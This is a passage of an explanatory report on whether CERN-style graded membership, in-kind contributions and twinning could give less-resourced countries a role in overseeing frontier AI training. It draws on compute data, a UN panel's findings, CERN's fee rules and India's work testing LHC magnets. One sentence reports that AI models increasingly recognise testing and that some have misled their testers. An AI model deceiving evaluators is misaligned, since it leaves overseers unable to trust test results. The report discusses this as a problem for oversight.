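# Can the partnerships behind large physics collaborations give less-resourced countries a role in overseeing frontier AI training?

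## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few well-funded companies, almost all in the United States and China, make these models, and people in nearly every country use them. Most governments have no way to check what those companies build.

Experimental physics has long had a similar problem. A large accelerator or telescope can cost more than many countries spend on all of science in a year. Yet physicists and engineers from such countries work on these instruments and supply parts for them, and some of their governments help decide how to run the instruments. The question here is whether the partnerships behind those projects could give less-resourced countries a role in overseeing frontier AI training. A less-resourced country here is one that lacks the money, chips or specialists to train frontier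 models itself.

### What a frontier training run is

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeating a cycle an enormous number of times. In each cycle, the model makes a prediction about a piece of text or other data, and the computer measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. The whole computation is called a training run, and it lasts weeks or months on many thousands of chips.

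Analysts measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ operations, and finds that frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run's total is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the duration. An H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 30 per cent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would complete about 1.6×10²⁶ operations in sixty days, and would need more than six months for a run the size of Grok 4's.

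*The price of the frontier* (Poleg), which charts Epoch AI's data, puts the cost of the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. That figure covers only the last step of development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. For two much smaller Chinese developers, it puts the share of final runs at 23 per cent (MiniMax) and 12 per cent (Z.ai). Three companies are a small sample, but on this pattern an inspector who watched only final runs would miss most of the computing, including any models that the developer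 trained and never released.

### Who can afford one, and where the computing power is

Many governments could afford a few hundred million dollars, but not the standing computing capacity behind a training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for the year.

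Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers had at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (Google DeepMind's is 1 to 2.5 million), so the order at the top is uncertain. Together the five had about a third of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI counts worldwide (Stanford HAI, 2026).

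Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Epoch AI, whose data do not capture every owner, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calculates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, counts only 32 countries with data centres suited to advanced AI. More than 150 countries have none, and Africa and South America together have almost none.

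### Evaluation, audit and verification

Oversight serves here as the umbrella word for three kinds of checking by people outside the developer.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers in Nairobi might ask a model for help running a mobile-money scam, in both English and Kikuyu, and count how often it refuses in each language.

Audit means checking a developer's records, processes and claims against a stated standard. Suppose a company has promised that, before releasing any model, it will test whether the model could help someone with biological weapons. An auditor would ask for the dated test logs and the minutes of the release decision, and compare them with the promise.

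Verification means using physical or computational evidence to check that a training run was what its developer declared. If a company declares a sixty-day run on 100,000 chips but electricity meters show the site at full load for four months, either the declaration is wrong or the chips were also doing something else, and the company has to explain which.

The distinction matters because success at one is little evidence of success at the others. A model can do well in every evaluation even though its developer skipped half the tests it had promised, and an auditor can find the paperwork in order even though the training run was three times the declared size.

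### Levels of access

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer, or the law, lets the outsider reach.

| Level of access | What the outsider can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Put questions to the released model, as any customer can | The model's internal workings; earlier versions |
| Pre-release access | Test a model before the public can use it, and report problems while the developer can still fix them | Usually the internal workings, and how the developer made the model |
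| The model's weights | Run the model on other computers, study its internal activity, retrain it | The training data and the history of the run |
| Training records | Read logs, descriptions of the data, interim test results and internal decisions | Proof that the records are complete and true |
| The data centre | Inspect chips, power use and network equipment | The purpose of a computation, unless records explain it |

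The levels are not strictly ordered. Anyone can download, run and test an open-weight model, so a university in Dakar with modest hardware already has the third level of access to such models without the fourth. Most leading developers sell closed models. Pre-release access to these goes mainly to a few AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members, whose institutes work together.

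Access to a model's weights is becoming more important as its answers alone become less informative. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and some have misled their testers. Evaluators can respond by checking a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, which they can't do through a public interface.

### Three arrangements from physics

Graded membership means an organisation offers several classes of membership with different fees and rights. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, an Associate Member State pays less than a full Member State, has fewer rights, and has no vote in the governing Council.

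An in-kind contribution is equipment, software or staff time that a partner supplies in place of money. The partners agree on its value and credit the supplier with that amount, which may differ from the actual cost. A country with good engineers and little foreign currency can contribute much of its share this way.

Twinning is a lasting partnership in which a stronger and a weaker institution exchange staff and work together. Unlike a training course, it continues after the first trainees have gone home.

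### What the UN panel reported, and where the 118 comes from

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), published on 1 July 2026, includes two findings directly relevant to the question here.

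Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and although the law requires some disclosures, "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share." The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is routine, and concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It also says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

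The other finding is that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions." This number is older than it looks. The panel took it from UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, a publication of the UN's trade and development body, which in turn credits the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). That report, from September 2024, is the origin, and it made a narrower claim. The advisory body took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which countries had endorsed each:

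- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024)

It found that 118 countries were party to none of them: 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of the 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the Western European and Others group.

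So the count measures signatures on a particular sample of seven initiatives. Several of these came from groups that most countries cannot simply join. Because the sample included a G7 statement, only G7 members could be party to all seven, and all of them were. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024. UNCTAD described the 118 countries as party to none of the seven initiatives. A UN Geneva news item (2025) about UNCTAD's report didn't mention the seven initiatives and described the 118 countries as "missing from global AI governance discussions altogether", although the advisory body had not counted participation in discussions. The panel's sentence leaves out the seven initiatives too.

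The count of 118 countries with no place in any discussion is also out of date. In February 2026, 89 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi, according to Global Government Forum (2026), a news outlet for civil servants. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. The finding about test data is more serious for this subject, because endorsing a declaration does not give a country any more test data.

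### The proposal, and four questions to ask of it

The most persuasive case for the proposal begins with the claim that, although training a frontier model takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, overseeing the training depends much more on skilled people. A country that could never pay for the data centre can pay for a dozen good testers. Some of the work even needs people from less-resourced countries. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. An oversight body could divide the work as physics collaborations do, with graded membership and fees that reflect national income. Members could contribute partly in kind, by running evaluations, checking records or lending inspectors, and twinned institutes could train the staff. In return, members would see results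 they cannot see now and have a say in what the body examines. The countries that host the developers would also gain, because findings checked by inspectors from many countries are harder to dismiss as one government's opinion.

The countries in a physics collaboration usually build the instrument together, so the project needs their contributions, but a frontier AI developer already owns or rents the computers it uses and doesn't need partners. In the panel's figures, private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Someone with power over the developers, most likely the government of the country where they operate, would have to want other countries involved in overseeing training.

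Parts of the proposal are easier to find in print than the whole. UNCTAD suggests a shared global facility on the CERN model, but to provide access to AI infrastructure, not to oversee the companies that already have it. The panel mentions national and regional AI safety institutes, and temporary postings to build regulators' technical skills, but doesn't say how the countries involved would divide the work or the authority. An oversight scheme therefore has to be assembled from such parts and from the records of the physics projects.

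We can compare arrangements as different as an accelerator and a network of government testers by asking four questions about a country's part in each: what it pays, what it sees, what work it does that others rely on, and what it decides.

The Global Dialogue shows why a seat alone is not enough. It puts "every nation at the same table", as the Secretary-General said when the panel's report came out (United Nations, 2026), which has some value for a government that no other forum had invited. But a seat requires little of a country, and it provides access only to the panel's report, which draws on existing research and which anyone can download. The seat doesn't oblige a country to do any work that other countries depend on for their safety. It also gives the country no power to decide anything about a training run, because the Dialogue, as the United Nations describes it, "is not a regulatory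 or enforcement body."

The third question probably best distinguishes a role from a seat. If a country does nothing that the others need, they can carry on without it when it objects or stays away. But if its laboratory is the only one that tests a certain component, or its evaluators are the only ones who can judge a model's answers in a certain language, somebody has to take over that work when the country is absent. This gives the country some influence even where it has no vote, though how much depends on how easily the others could replace it.

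## CERN: what full and associate members pay and receive

CERN runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an underground ring in which beams of protons collide inside four large detectors. Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and its *Our Member States* now lists 25 members and eleven associates. A country's government can join CERN as a full or associate member, or one of its universities can join one of the collaborations of institutes that built and operate the detectors. Many countries do both. The two routes differ in price and voting rights, and a small country usually gets more say through its universities, for far less money.

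### How full members divide the bill

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a Member State's payment depends on its average net national income over the latest three years with available statistics. The Council of member governments can cap any one country's share of a programme. It can also reduce a country's bill in special circumstances, in particular when income per head is low. A state that joins late pays extra towards equipment that earlier members funded, and CERN takes that sum off the other members' bills.

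CERN's members owe CHF 1,232 million in total for 2026, according to its *Member States' Contributions*. Germany pays 251.9 million, the United Kingdom 185.7 million and France 159.7 million. Estonia pays the least, 2.1 million. Each member has one vote in the Council, although Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia. Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Spain together provide 65 per cent of the money, but passing a budget requires a two-thirds majority of the states voting. If all 25 members vote, those five cannot pass or block a budget on their own.

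A member loses its vote only when its unpaid contributions exceed the total due from it for the current year and the year before. Even then, two-thirds of the members can let it keep voting if they accept that the failure to pay was beyond its control.

### The associate status of 2010

Until 2010 all of CERN's member states were European, although its Convention doesn't require this. In June of that year the Council opened membership to countries anywhere and created today's associate status. Money was part of the reason. According to *Broader horizons ahead*, CERN's article about the decision, the new rules would help the laboratory find new resources and encourage states whose scientists already worked there to establish formal ties.

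An applicant for the status needs a solid base in particle physics, a sufficiently developed industry and a government willing to pay for basic research over the long term. CERN has to benefit too, as the Council did not design the status as aid. Tsesmelis (2017), CERN's head of relations with associate and non-member states, wrote in *CERN's Enlargement Policy* that "enlargement is not an aim in and of itself." He wanted the laboratory to concentrate on countries that could bring expertise, while helping to build capacity where the field was young.

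The minimum price of associate status follows a short formula:

*A* = the larger of 0.10 × *T* and *F*

Here *A* is the associate's minimum annual payment, *T* is the contribution it would owe as a full member, and *F* is a floor of CHF 1 million. Since 2019 CERN and the applicant have also considered how many scientists the country sends and what facilities it offers to European physicists, so they may agree on more than a tenth of *T*. Under newer agreements, the floor rises each year with CERN's costs. A country on its way to full membership pays at least 25 per cent of *T* at first, then a rising share, and must be an associate for at least two years.

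The last column is a rough estimate of what each associate would owe as a full member, calculated as if its 2026 payment were exactly a tenth of the full contribution. If a country has agreed to pay more than a tenth, its full contribution would be lower than the figure shown.

| Associate | Payment in 2026 (CHF million) | Share of all members' and associates' payments | Implied full contribution (CHF million) |
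|---|---|---|---|
| India | 18.9 | 1.48% | 189 |
| Brazil | 11.0 | 0.86% | 110 |
| Türkiye | 5.4 | 0.43% | 54 |
| Pakistan | 2.0 | 0.16% | 20 |
| Ireland | 1.8 | 0.14% | 18 |
| Cyprus | 1.2 | 0.09% | Different terms in 2026 |
| Latvia | 1.1 | 0.08% | Hidden by the floor |
| Ukraine | 1.0 | 0.08% | 10 |
| Croatia | 1.0 | 0.08% | Hidden by the floor |
| Lithuania | 1.0 | 0.08% | Hidden by the floor |

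The associates other than Cyprus together owe CHF 43.2 million. Including Cyprus, which CERN still listed for 2026 as preparing for full membership, they account for about 3.5 per cent of all national payments. Chile signed its agreement in 2025 and does not appear in the 2026 figures.

As a full member, India would pay CHF 189 million, making it the second-largest contributor, slightly ahead of the United Kingdom. As an associate member it pays a tenth of that, which is still more than eleven of the 25 full members pay. Pakistan, also an associate member, pays CHF 2.01 million, almost as much as Estonia, a full member that pays CHF 2.07 million. The discount benefits a large economy that could not justify the full contribution, but only full members can vote, however much an associate member pays.

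The associate discount is smaller for small economies. A tenth of Estonia's contribution is about CHF 207,000, but as an associate it would pay the minimum, which is nearly half of what it pays now. The minimum applies to any country whose full contribution would be under CHF 10 million, which on the 2026 scale means an economy roughly the size of Hungary's or smaller. All but a few African economies are in that range. A country with less than half of Estonia's national income would, on paper, owe more as an associate than as a full member.

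### What an associate gets for its money

CERN offers associate members standard terms. Cyprus signed a recent version in August 2025, which was printed with the ratifying law in the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus, *Ν. 4(IIΙ) 2026* (2026). Cypriot scientists and students can take part in CERN's research and training. The government can send delegates to the Council and its Finance Committee, where they may speak but not vote. If the Finance Committee votes on a recommendation, it must record any opinion Cyprus expresses and pass it to the Council. Cyprus also has an observer on the Scientific Policy Committee.

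An associate member's delegates cannot attend the Council's closed sessions, which cover much more than personnel matters. In its closed session of June 2025, the Council appointed the directors for 2026 to 2030 and discussed how to fund and govern a possible successor to the LHC, according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Second Session of the Council* (2025). Associates also had no delegates in the room when the Council approved the measures that CERN may take against those that fall behind on their payments.

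Cypriots can apply for CERN staff posts, but only on limited-duration contracts, and Cypriot firms can bid for CERN orders. The combined value of these salaries and orders should not exceed what Cyprus pays CERN that year. If the total gets close to that limit, CERN can stop considering Cypriot bids and job applications until it falls. CERN does not guarantee that the total will reach the limit.

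Full members have a different rule for supply contracts. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines a country's return coefficient as its percentage share of the value of these contracts divided by its percentage share of the budget over the same period. A member with 5 per cent of the contract value and 4 per cent of the budget has a coefficient of 1.25. CERN calls a member "well balanced" at 1 or above and "poorly balanced" below 1. In the list for the year from March 2026, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland are well balanced, and Germany and the United Kingdom are not. A full member's firms can therefore earn more than the country's proportional share. Pakistan, Lithuania and Ukraine are among the associate members that have already reached their ceilings for 2026, so their firms can probably sell little more to CERN this year.

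The terms on late payment are also stricter for associates. Once Cyprus owes a full year's contribution, the Council may suspend Cyprus's rights under the agreement. But the Council waived half of Ukraine's payment for 2022 and all of its payments for 2023 through 2026, and the full members covered the gap in proportion to their shares (CERN, 2026).

Cyprus could not build a research community large enough for full membership, even though it is in the European Union. It applied in 2009 and became an associate preparing for membership in 2016. A CERN task force visited in 2022 and found that Cyprus was meeting its obligations, but that its community of physicists was too small and needed more funding before full membership would benefit both sides. In 2024 the government asked to become an ordinary associate instead.

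### Joining an experiment

CERN's budget pays for the accelerator, but since the 1980s the institutes that use a detector have built it, mostly through in-kind contributions, and shared its running costs. *Governance of CERN and the Large Experiments* (Wells, 2024) describes CERN as typically just one of the paying institutes. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest collaborations, each have more than 3,000 members. A university can join a collaboration even if its government has no status at CERN.

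The ATLAS Collaboration's *Collaboration membership* sets out what member institutions pay and do. A new institution pays an entry fee, part of which it can supply in kind, such as software. It then pays about CHF 10,000 a year towards running costs for each author with a PhD, and nothing for students. It must also contribute to detector upgrades and take on operating tasks, such as shifts and data quality checks, with a heavier load in the first two years. In return, its qualified members sign the collaboration's papers, and the institution gets one vote, whatever its size, in the Collaboration Board, which takes the major decisions.

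A university with five PhD physicists in ATLAS would thus pay around CHF 50,000 a year in running costs and have a vote. The cheapest associate status gives a government no vote and costs at least CHF 1 million a year, which would cover the running costs of about a hundred PhD physicists. The university also has to pay a lot for salaries, travel and upgrade work, but a country has to pay its scientists under either arrangement if it wants to do any research at CERN.

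CMS works in much the same way. Each institute has one delegate and one vote, and the board typically decides by consensus (CMS Collaboration, 2015). ALICE, the LHC experiment that specialises in collisions of heavy nuclei, charges an entry fee of at least CHF 50,000 (ALICE Collaboration, *ALICE Constitution*, 2024).

The way the institutes share running costs also makes them depend on one another. CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation* (2014), a template for agreements with the institutes and the agencies that fund them, divides the costs into three categories:

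- Common costs, which the whole collaboration shares in proportion to its PhD authors, normally in cash.
- The upkeep of individual parts of the detector. An institute that supplied a component must also help to provide the people, money and spare parts to keep it working.
- General services, which CERN pays for as the host.

The funding agencies meet in a Resources Review Board, normally twice a year, to approve the common costs and how to share them. A small group of scrutineers reviews the estimates first. If the agencies can't agree, the last agreed arrangement stays in force. The memorandum that sets out these terms isn't legally binding. It relies on the fact that the experiment fails if enough institutes stop doing their part. A funding agency that wants to leave has to give eighteen months' notice and negotiate compensation.

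Each institute has one vote in these boards, so a country with thirty institutes has thirty votes. A university's vote in ATLAS gives it an equal say over the detector it works on, but no say over the accelerator, CERN's budget or the choice of Director-General, all of which the Council controls. Associate membership also gives a country access to staff jobs and lets its companies bid for contracts, which a university cannot obtain for its country by joining an experiment.

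Small groups have some ways to join. An institute new to ATLAS usually spends its first year as the guest of an existing member. Before it applies, it needs permanent staff and typically more than one faculty member. Where a country's physics community is still developing, several small institutes can join as a cluster that shares one vote and one set of obligations. CMS lets an institute with a single faculty member join with limited rights.

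Universities can take part in CERN experiments long before their country joins CERN. University College Dublin has worked on the CMS and LHCb experiments since the early 2000s, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Lawless signs Associate Membership Agreement on behalf of Ireland*. Ireland became an associate member in October 2025.

Few scientists from the poorest countries have come to CERN by either route. Tsesmelis (2024), in *CERN International Relations Update*, gives the number of users (visiting scientists who work on CERN's experiments) by the country of their home institute at the end of 2023. South Africa had 61 and Mexico had 56, though neither country was a full or associate member. All African institutes together had only 112 of the 12,370 users, and Nigeria had two. Where a university has no particle physicists, a fee of CHF 10,000 per physicist is probably not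 the main obstacle.

### Pakistan's two reviews

Pakistan has the lowest income per head of any associate member, so its experience is the most relevant to less-resourced countries. It signed a cooperation agreement with CERN in 1994, helped build CMS and ATLAS, and became an associate on 31 July 2015. Its workshops have made heavy mechanical parts for CERN, and the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission leads the work.

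The Council normally reviews each associate every five years. Pakistan's first five years ended in July 2020, but the task force of five experts did not meet until March 2022, and only online (Daily Times, 2022). A second task force visited Pakistan from 24 to 28 August 2025, touring sites including the National Centre for Physics, a nuclear research institute, a cancer hospital and a laser institute (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN)'s delegation visits Pakistan*, 2025).

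Neither CERN nor Pakistan appears to have published either task force's findings. Pakistan was still an associate member in 2026, so the reviews have not ended its membership, but the public claims about the benefits of membership come from the Pakistani side. A statement quoted by Dawn credits the membership with "training a new generation of scientists and engineers" but gives no numbers.

Pakistan had only 30 users at CERN at the end of 2023, eight years after it became an associate and half as many as South Africa. Dividing its 2026 fee by that number gives about CHF 67,000 a year for each user. The comparison is a little unfair to Pakistan, because the count leaves out engineers and technicians who make parts at home. Without the task forces' reports, an outsider can't tell how much that work has grown since 2015, or how much of it would have happened anyway under the 1994 agreement.

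### How CERN ended cooperation with Russia

Russia had observer status at CERN, which allowed it to attend open Council sessions, but it was never a full or associate member. Its institutes worked on the experiments under a cooperation agreement. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) near Moscow, an international body with its own agreement.

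The Council suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. Cooperation agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. In December 2023 the Council decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024, as CERN (2023) had announced.

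The Russian institutes' place in the experiments could not protect them, because CERN's agreement with a country prevails where it conflicts with the running-cost memorandum. An institute's vote in a detector collaboration therefore depends on its country's relationship with CERN. The Council can end that relationship, and only full members vote in the Council.

The Russian institutes did work that others relied on, and replacing it took time and money. CERN and its partners had to find CHF 2.3 million a year for running the experiments, plus CHF 50 million over several years for equipment that Russia had planned to supply in kind. After the invasion, ATLAS scientists worked to transfer tasks and know-how to other institutes. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research, thought this had succeeded in most cases, but that there might be "exceptions where science will suffer."

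When CERN helped Russian-affiliated scientists look for posts elsewhere, it gave priority to people who were essential to running the accelerator or the experiments. About 90 scientists found affiliations in Europe or the United States that let them stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, with access to their data for another year. Although Russia provides nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget, JINR kept its agreement, but it can't start new joint projects. Being hard to replace gave the Russian institutes about two and a half years and let some of their staff stay, but it gave Russia no power over the decision.

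### The four questions

| | Full member | Associate member | Institute in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it pay? | A share based on national income: CHF 2.1 million to 251.9 million in 2026 | At least a tenth of the full contribution, with a floor of CHF 1 million | About CHF 10,000 a year per PhD author, an entry fee and staff time |
| What does it see? | All Council business | Council business outside closed sessions | The detector's data before publication |
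| What work do others rely on? | None that the status itself requires | None that the status itself requires | Shifts, data checks, and upkeep of the parts it supplied |
| What does it decide? | One vote on the budget, the programme and the Director-General | Nothing, though it may speak | One vote on the affairs of the detector collaboration |

CERN must publish its results or make them generally available, so even a country with no formal status at CERN can read them. Joining lets a country see the data and plans earlier. The Cyprus agreement requires the country to pay, grant CERN and its staff legal privileges, and submit to review. A government could meet all these obligations without its physicists doing any work that other countries would miss.

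## India and the Large Hadron Collider: paying with equipment and testing work

India helped to build the LHC two decades before it became an associate member of CERN. It contributed equipment to the accelerator rather than cash, and sent engineers to CERN to test the collider's magnets. Other countries relied on these contributions in a way that they don't rely on an associate member's fee.

### The 1991 agreement and the 1996 protocol

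Indian physicists have taken part in CERN experiments since the 1960s, according to CERN's *India*. In March 1991 India's Department of Atomic Energy, which runs several accelerator and nuclear laboratories, signed a ten-year cooperation agreement with CERN. The department's accelerator centre at Indore then delivered a few subsystems for LEP, the collider that occupied the tunnel before the LHC. Core Sector Communique's *India at The Large Hadron Collider A Backgrounder* (2012), a briefing for a government meeting, says these deliveries showed that the arrangement could work.

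In December 1994, CERN's Council approved the LHC as a two-stage project that would finish in 2008, but offered to build it in one stage if non-member states contributed enough. India signed a protocol to join the construction on 29 March 1996. That December, the Council chose the single stage, although the member states were cutting their own payments by 7.5 to 9.3 per cent. CERN (1996) valued India's contribution at $12.5 million and an American one, which included work on two detectors, at $530 million. The monetary value of India's contribution alone would have given the country little influence.

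*Indian Contribution to the Large Hadron Collider project CERN* (Karmarkar, 2003), written for an Indian audience, lists India's two main motives for contributing to the LHC. Indian physicists wanted to use the collider through the CMS and ALICE experiments, and the country wanted to demonstrate its strength in advanced technology.

### How CERN credited Indian work

The protocol provided only for contributions in kind. Sahni (2008), in *Indian Participation in LHC and a Glimpse of the Road Ahead*, describes the procedure:

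1. A joint committee chose each item. The directors of the Indore centre and of the LHC project chaired it together, and it met twice a year, once in India and once at CERN.
2. The committee valued the item at "European cost", whatever it cost to make in India.
3. Half of that value counted as India's contribution to the LHC.
4. CERN credited the other half to an "Indian Fund", which paid for Indian scientists' stays at CERN and other expenses.

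Those other expenses included foreign-currency purchases that India needed for some of its deliveries, as Bhanage, Dwivedi and colleagues explain in *Indian Participation in LHC, SPL and CTF-3 Projects at CERN, Switzerland*. CERN based its payments on contributions it had received, according to its *Protocol to the 1991 Co-operation Agreement* (2005).

If India delivers a batch of power supplies that would cost CHF 10 million in Europe, CERN records a contribution of CHF 5 million and pays CHF 5 million into the Fund. CERN therefore gets the equipment for half its European price. India's net cost depends on what the batch cost to make. If Indian firms made it for CHF 6 million, India spends a net CHF 1 million after the payment into the Fund and receives credit for CHF 5 million. If the work went badly and cost CHF 12 million, India spends a net CHF 7 million for the same credit.

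India therefore gives up less than its credited contribution whenever it can make an item for less than the European price. The rule favours a country with low wages and good engineers, but leaves it with the risk of cost overruns. The calculation slightly overstates India's advantage, because money in the Fund could be spent only on the agreed purposes and so was less useful than cash.

### What India delivered, and what it was worth

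Much of the equipment protected or corrected the LHC's superconducting magnets. These carry very large currents without resistance as long as they stay cold enough. If part of a magnet warms up, its resistance returns and the magnet heats suddenly, which engineers call a quench.

| Item | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning jacks | 7,080 | Support magnets weighing about 32 tonnes and adjust their position to within 0.05 mm |
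| Sextupole corrector magnets | 1,146 | Correct errors in the field of the main bending magnets |
| Decapole and octupole corrector magnets | 616 | Correct finer errors in the same field |
| Quench heater power supplies | 5,500 | Heat a quenching magnet evenly so that no one spot burns out |
| Local protection units | 1,435 | Detect a quench and trigger the heaters |

The Indore centre designed the jacks, and firms in Bangalore and Indore made them. Puntambekar, Bagre and colleagues report in *Experiences with the Manufacturing, Testing and Quality Control* that India supplied half of the corrector magnets needed for the main bending magnets, and the other half came from Europe.

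Indian and CERN accounts give several totals for the value of India's work on the accelerator. The last column of the table shows half of each total, the part that counted as India's contribution.

| Value (CHF million) | What it measures | Half (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4 | The commitment in the 1996 protocol, equal to $25 million | 17.2 |
| 43 | Probably the work supplied by April 2008 | 21.5 |
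| 60.4 | The commitment after CERN asked India for more | 30.2 |

By 2001–02 the two sides had identified items worth about CHF 34 million, according to Core Sector Communique, and CERN then asked India to go beyond the original commitment. Sahni gives a figure of 43 million without explaining it. This is most likely the full European value of what India had supplied by then, since the credited half of 60.4 million would be only about 30 million. The $12.5 million that CERN announced in 1996 is half of $25 million because it is the net value, after CERN's payments into the Fund. CERN also announced Russia's contribution as a net value, which suggests a similar arrangement.

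Each of these sums is under 1 per cent of the cost of the LHC, which was about €4.5 billion according to the Indian briefing.

### Testing the magnets

The factories that built the LHC's main magnets could not test them at their working temperature, 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, so CERN had to test 1,706 magnet assemblies itself in its SM18 hall before installing them. Chohan's *Testing of the LHC Magnets in Cryogenic Conditions* gives a reference schedule of 108 hours for one magnet: a day to connect it and pump out the air, 26 hours to cool it, 36 hours of tests, and 22 hours to warm and disconnect it.

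As part of the test, engineers "trained" each magnet by raising the current until the magnet quenched, cooling it again and repeating the process. A good magnet usually reached a higher current each time. The engineers also checked each magnet's insulation and protection systems, and measured the magnetic field of a sample of the magnets.

Magnet testing was slow at first. In 2001 and 2002 CERN's specialists treated each magnet as a research project, spent 20 to 30 days on it, and tested only 21, according to Chohan (2007), in *LHC magnet tests*. CERN had planned to hire a contractor to run the tests, but by early 2002 it had ruled this out for technical and organisational reasons. Running twelve test benches round the clock would take at least 24 people, but CERN could spare only seven, none of them experienced in the work (Chohan, *Operation for LHC Cryomagnet Tests*).

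India's Department of Atomic Energy offered to fill the gap. More than 90 engineers and physicists from four of its institutions each spent a year at CERN. Bhanage and colleagues put the Indian staff's testing work at 100 person-years, twice the figure Karmarkar listed in 2003. They add 20 person-years for helping to commission the LHC's equipment. Some of the tests were made at room temperature.

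India insisted on the one-year limit, which made the work harder to organise. Newcomers needed mentoring before they were productive, and the team had to keep at least 15 experienced people among its 24. Language was also a problem, because the Indian engineers spoke English while the contractors' teams that cooled, moved and connected the magnets spoke mainly French. The operation team, which ran the tests, helped devise a web-based system that texted each team in its own language when a magnet was ready for it.

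#### Who wrote the test plan

Chohan and Hemelsoet recall in *LHC Magnet Tests* that when the operation team started work in November 2002, nobody had clearly established which tests a magnet needed. The team, made up mainly of Indians with some CERN accelerator operators, sought agreement on a "To-Do-List", the minimum set of tests for each magnet. Specialists who wanted extra tests then had to request them in advance. The operation staff also wrote the detailed procedures after consulting the experts, and Chohan credits this documentation to the Indian engineers alone.

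The team's most important change was to the rules for training magnets. At first every bending magnet had to reach a field about 8 per cent higher than the LHC needed, and recovering from each quench took three or four hours. In 2003 the team noticed that about 80 per cent of good magnets passed 8.33 tesla, the field the LHC needed, by their second quench, and that further quenches revealed little more about their quality. CERN's magnet experts accepted a new rule that a magnet passed if it slightly exceeded 8.33 tesla after two quenches. A later rule let a magnet that failed this test pass if it reached about 8.6 tesla on the third quench. The testers could change the standard by producing evidence, but they needed the experts' consent.

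#### Who ran the tests

The operation team ran them day and night. The cooling plant could handle only about six magnets at once, so the shift leader decided which magnets to cool, test or warm first. Dugad (2014), in *Indian Contributions in LHC*, credits Indian engineers with testing about 1,900 magnets, a total that must include repeats. Chohan's accounts support the engineers' central role, but CERN's operators worked in the same team, and the contractors' work was essential.

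The number of tests rose from 76 in 2003 to 456 in 2004 and 703 in 2005. CERN was also adding test benches until June 2004, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the new rules. The team finished on 23 February 2007, a few weeks after its target date. About 3 per cent of the bending magnets and 6 per cent of the short straight sections, which contain the focusing magnets, failed badly enough for CERN to repair or reject them.

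#### Who decided acceptance

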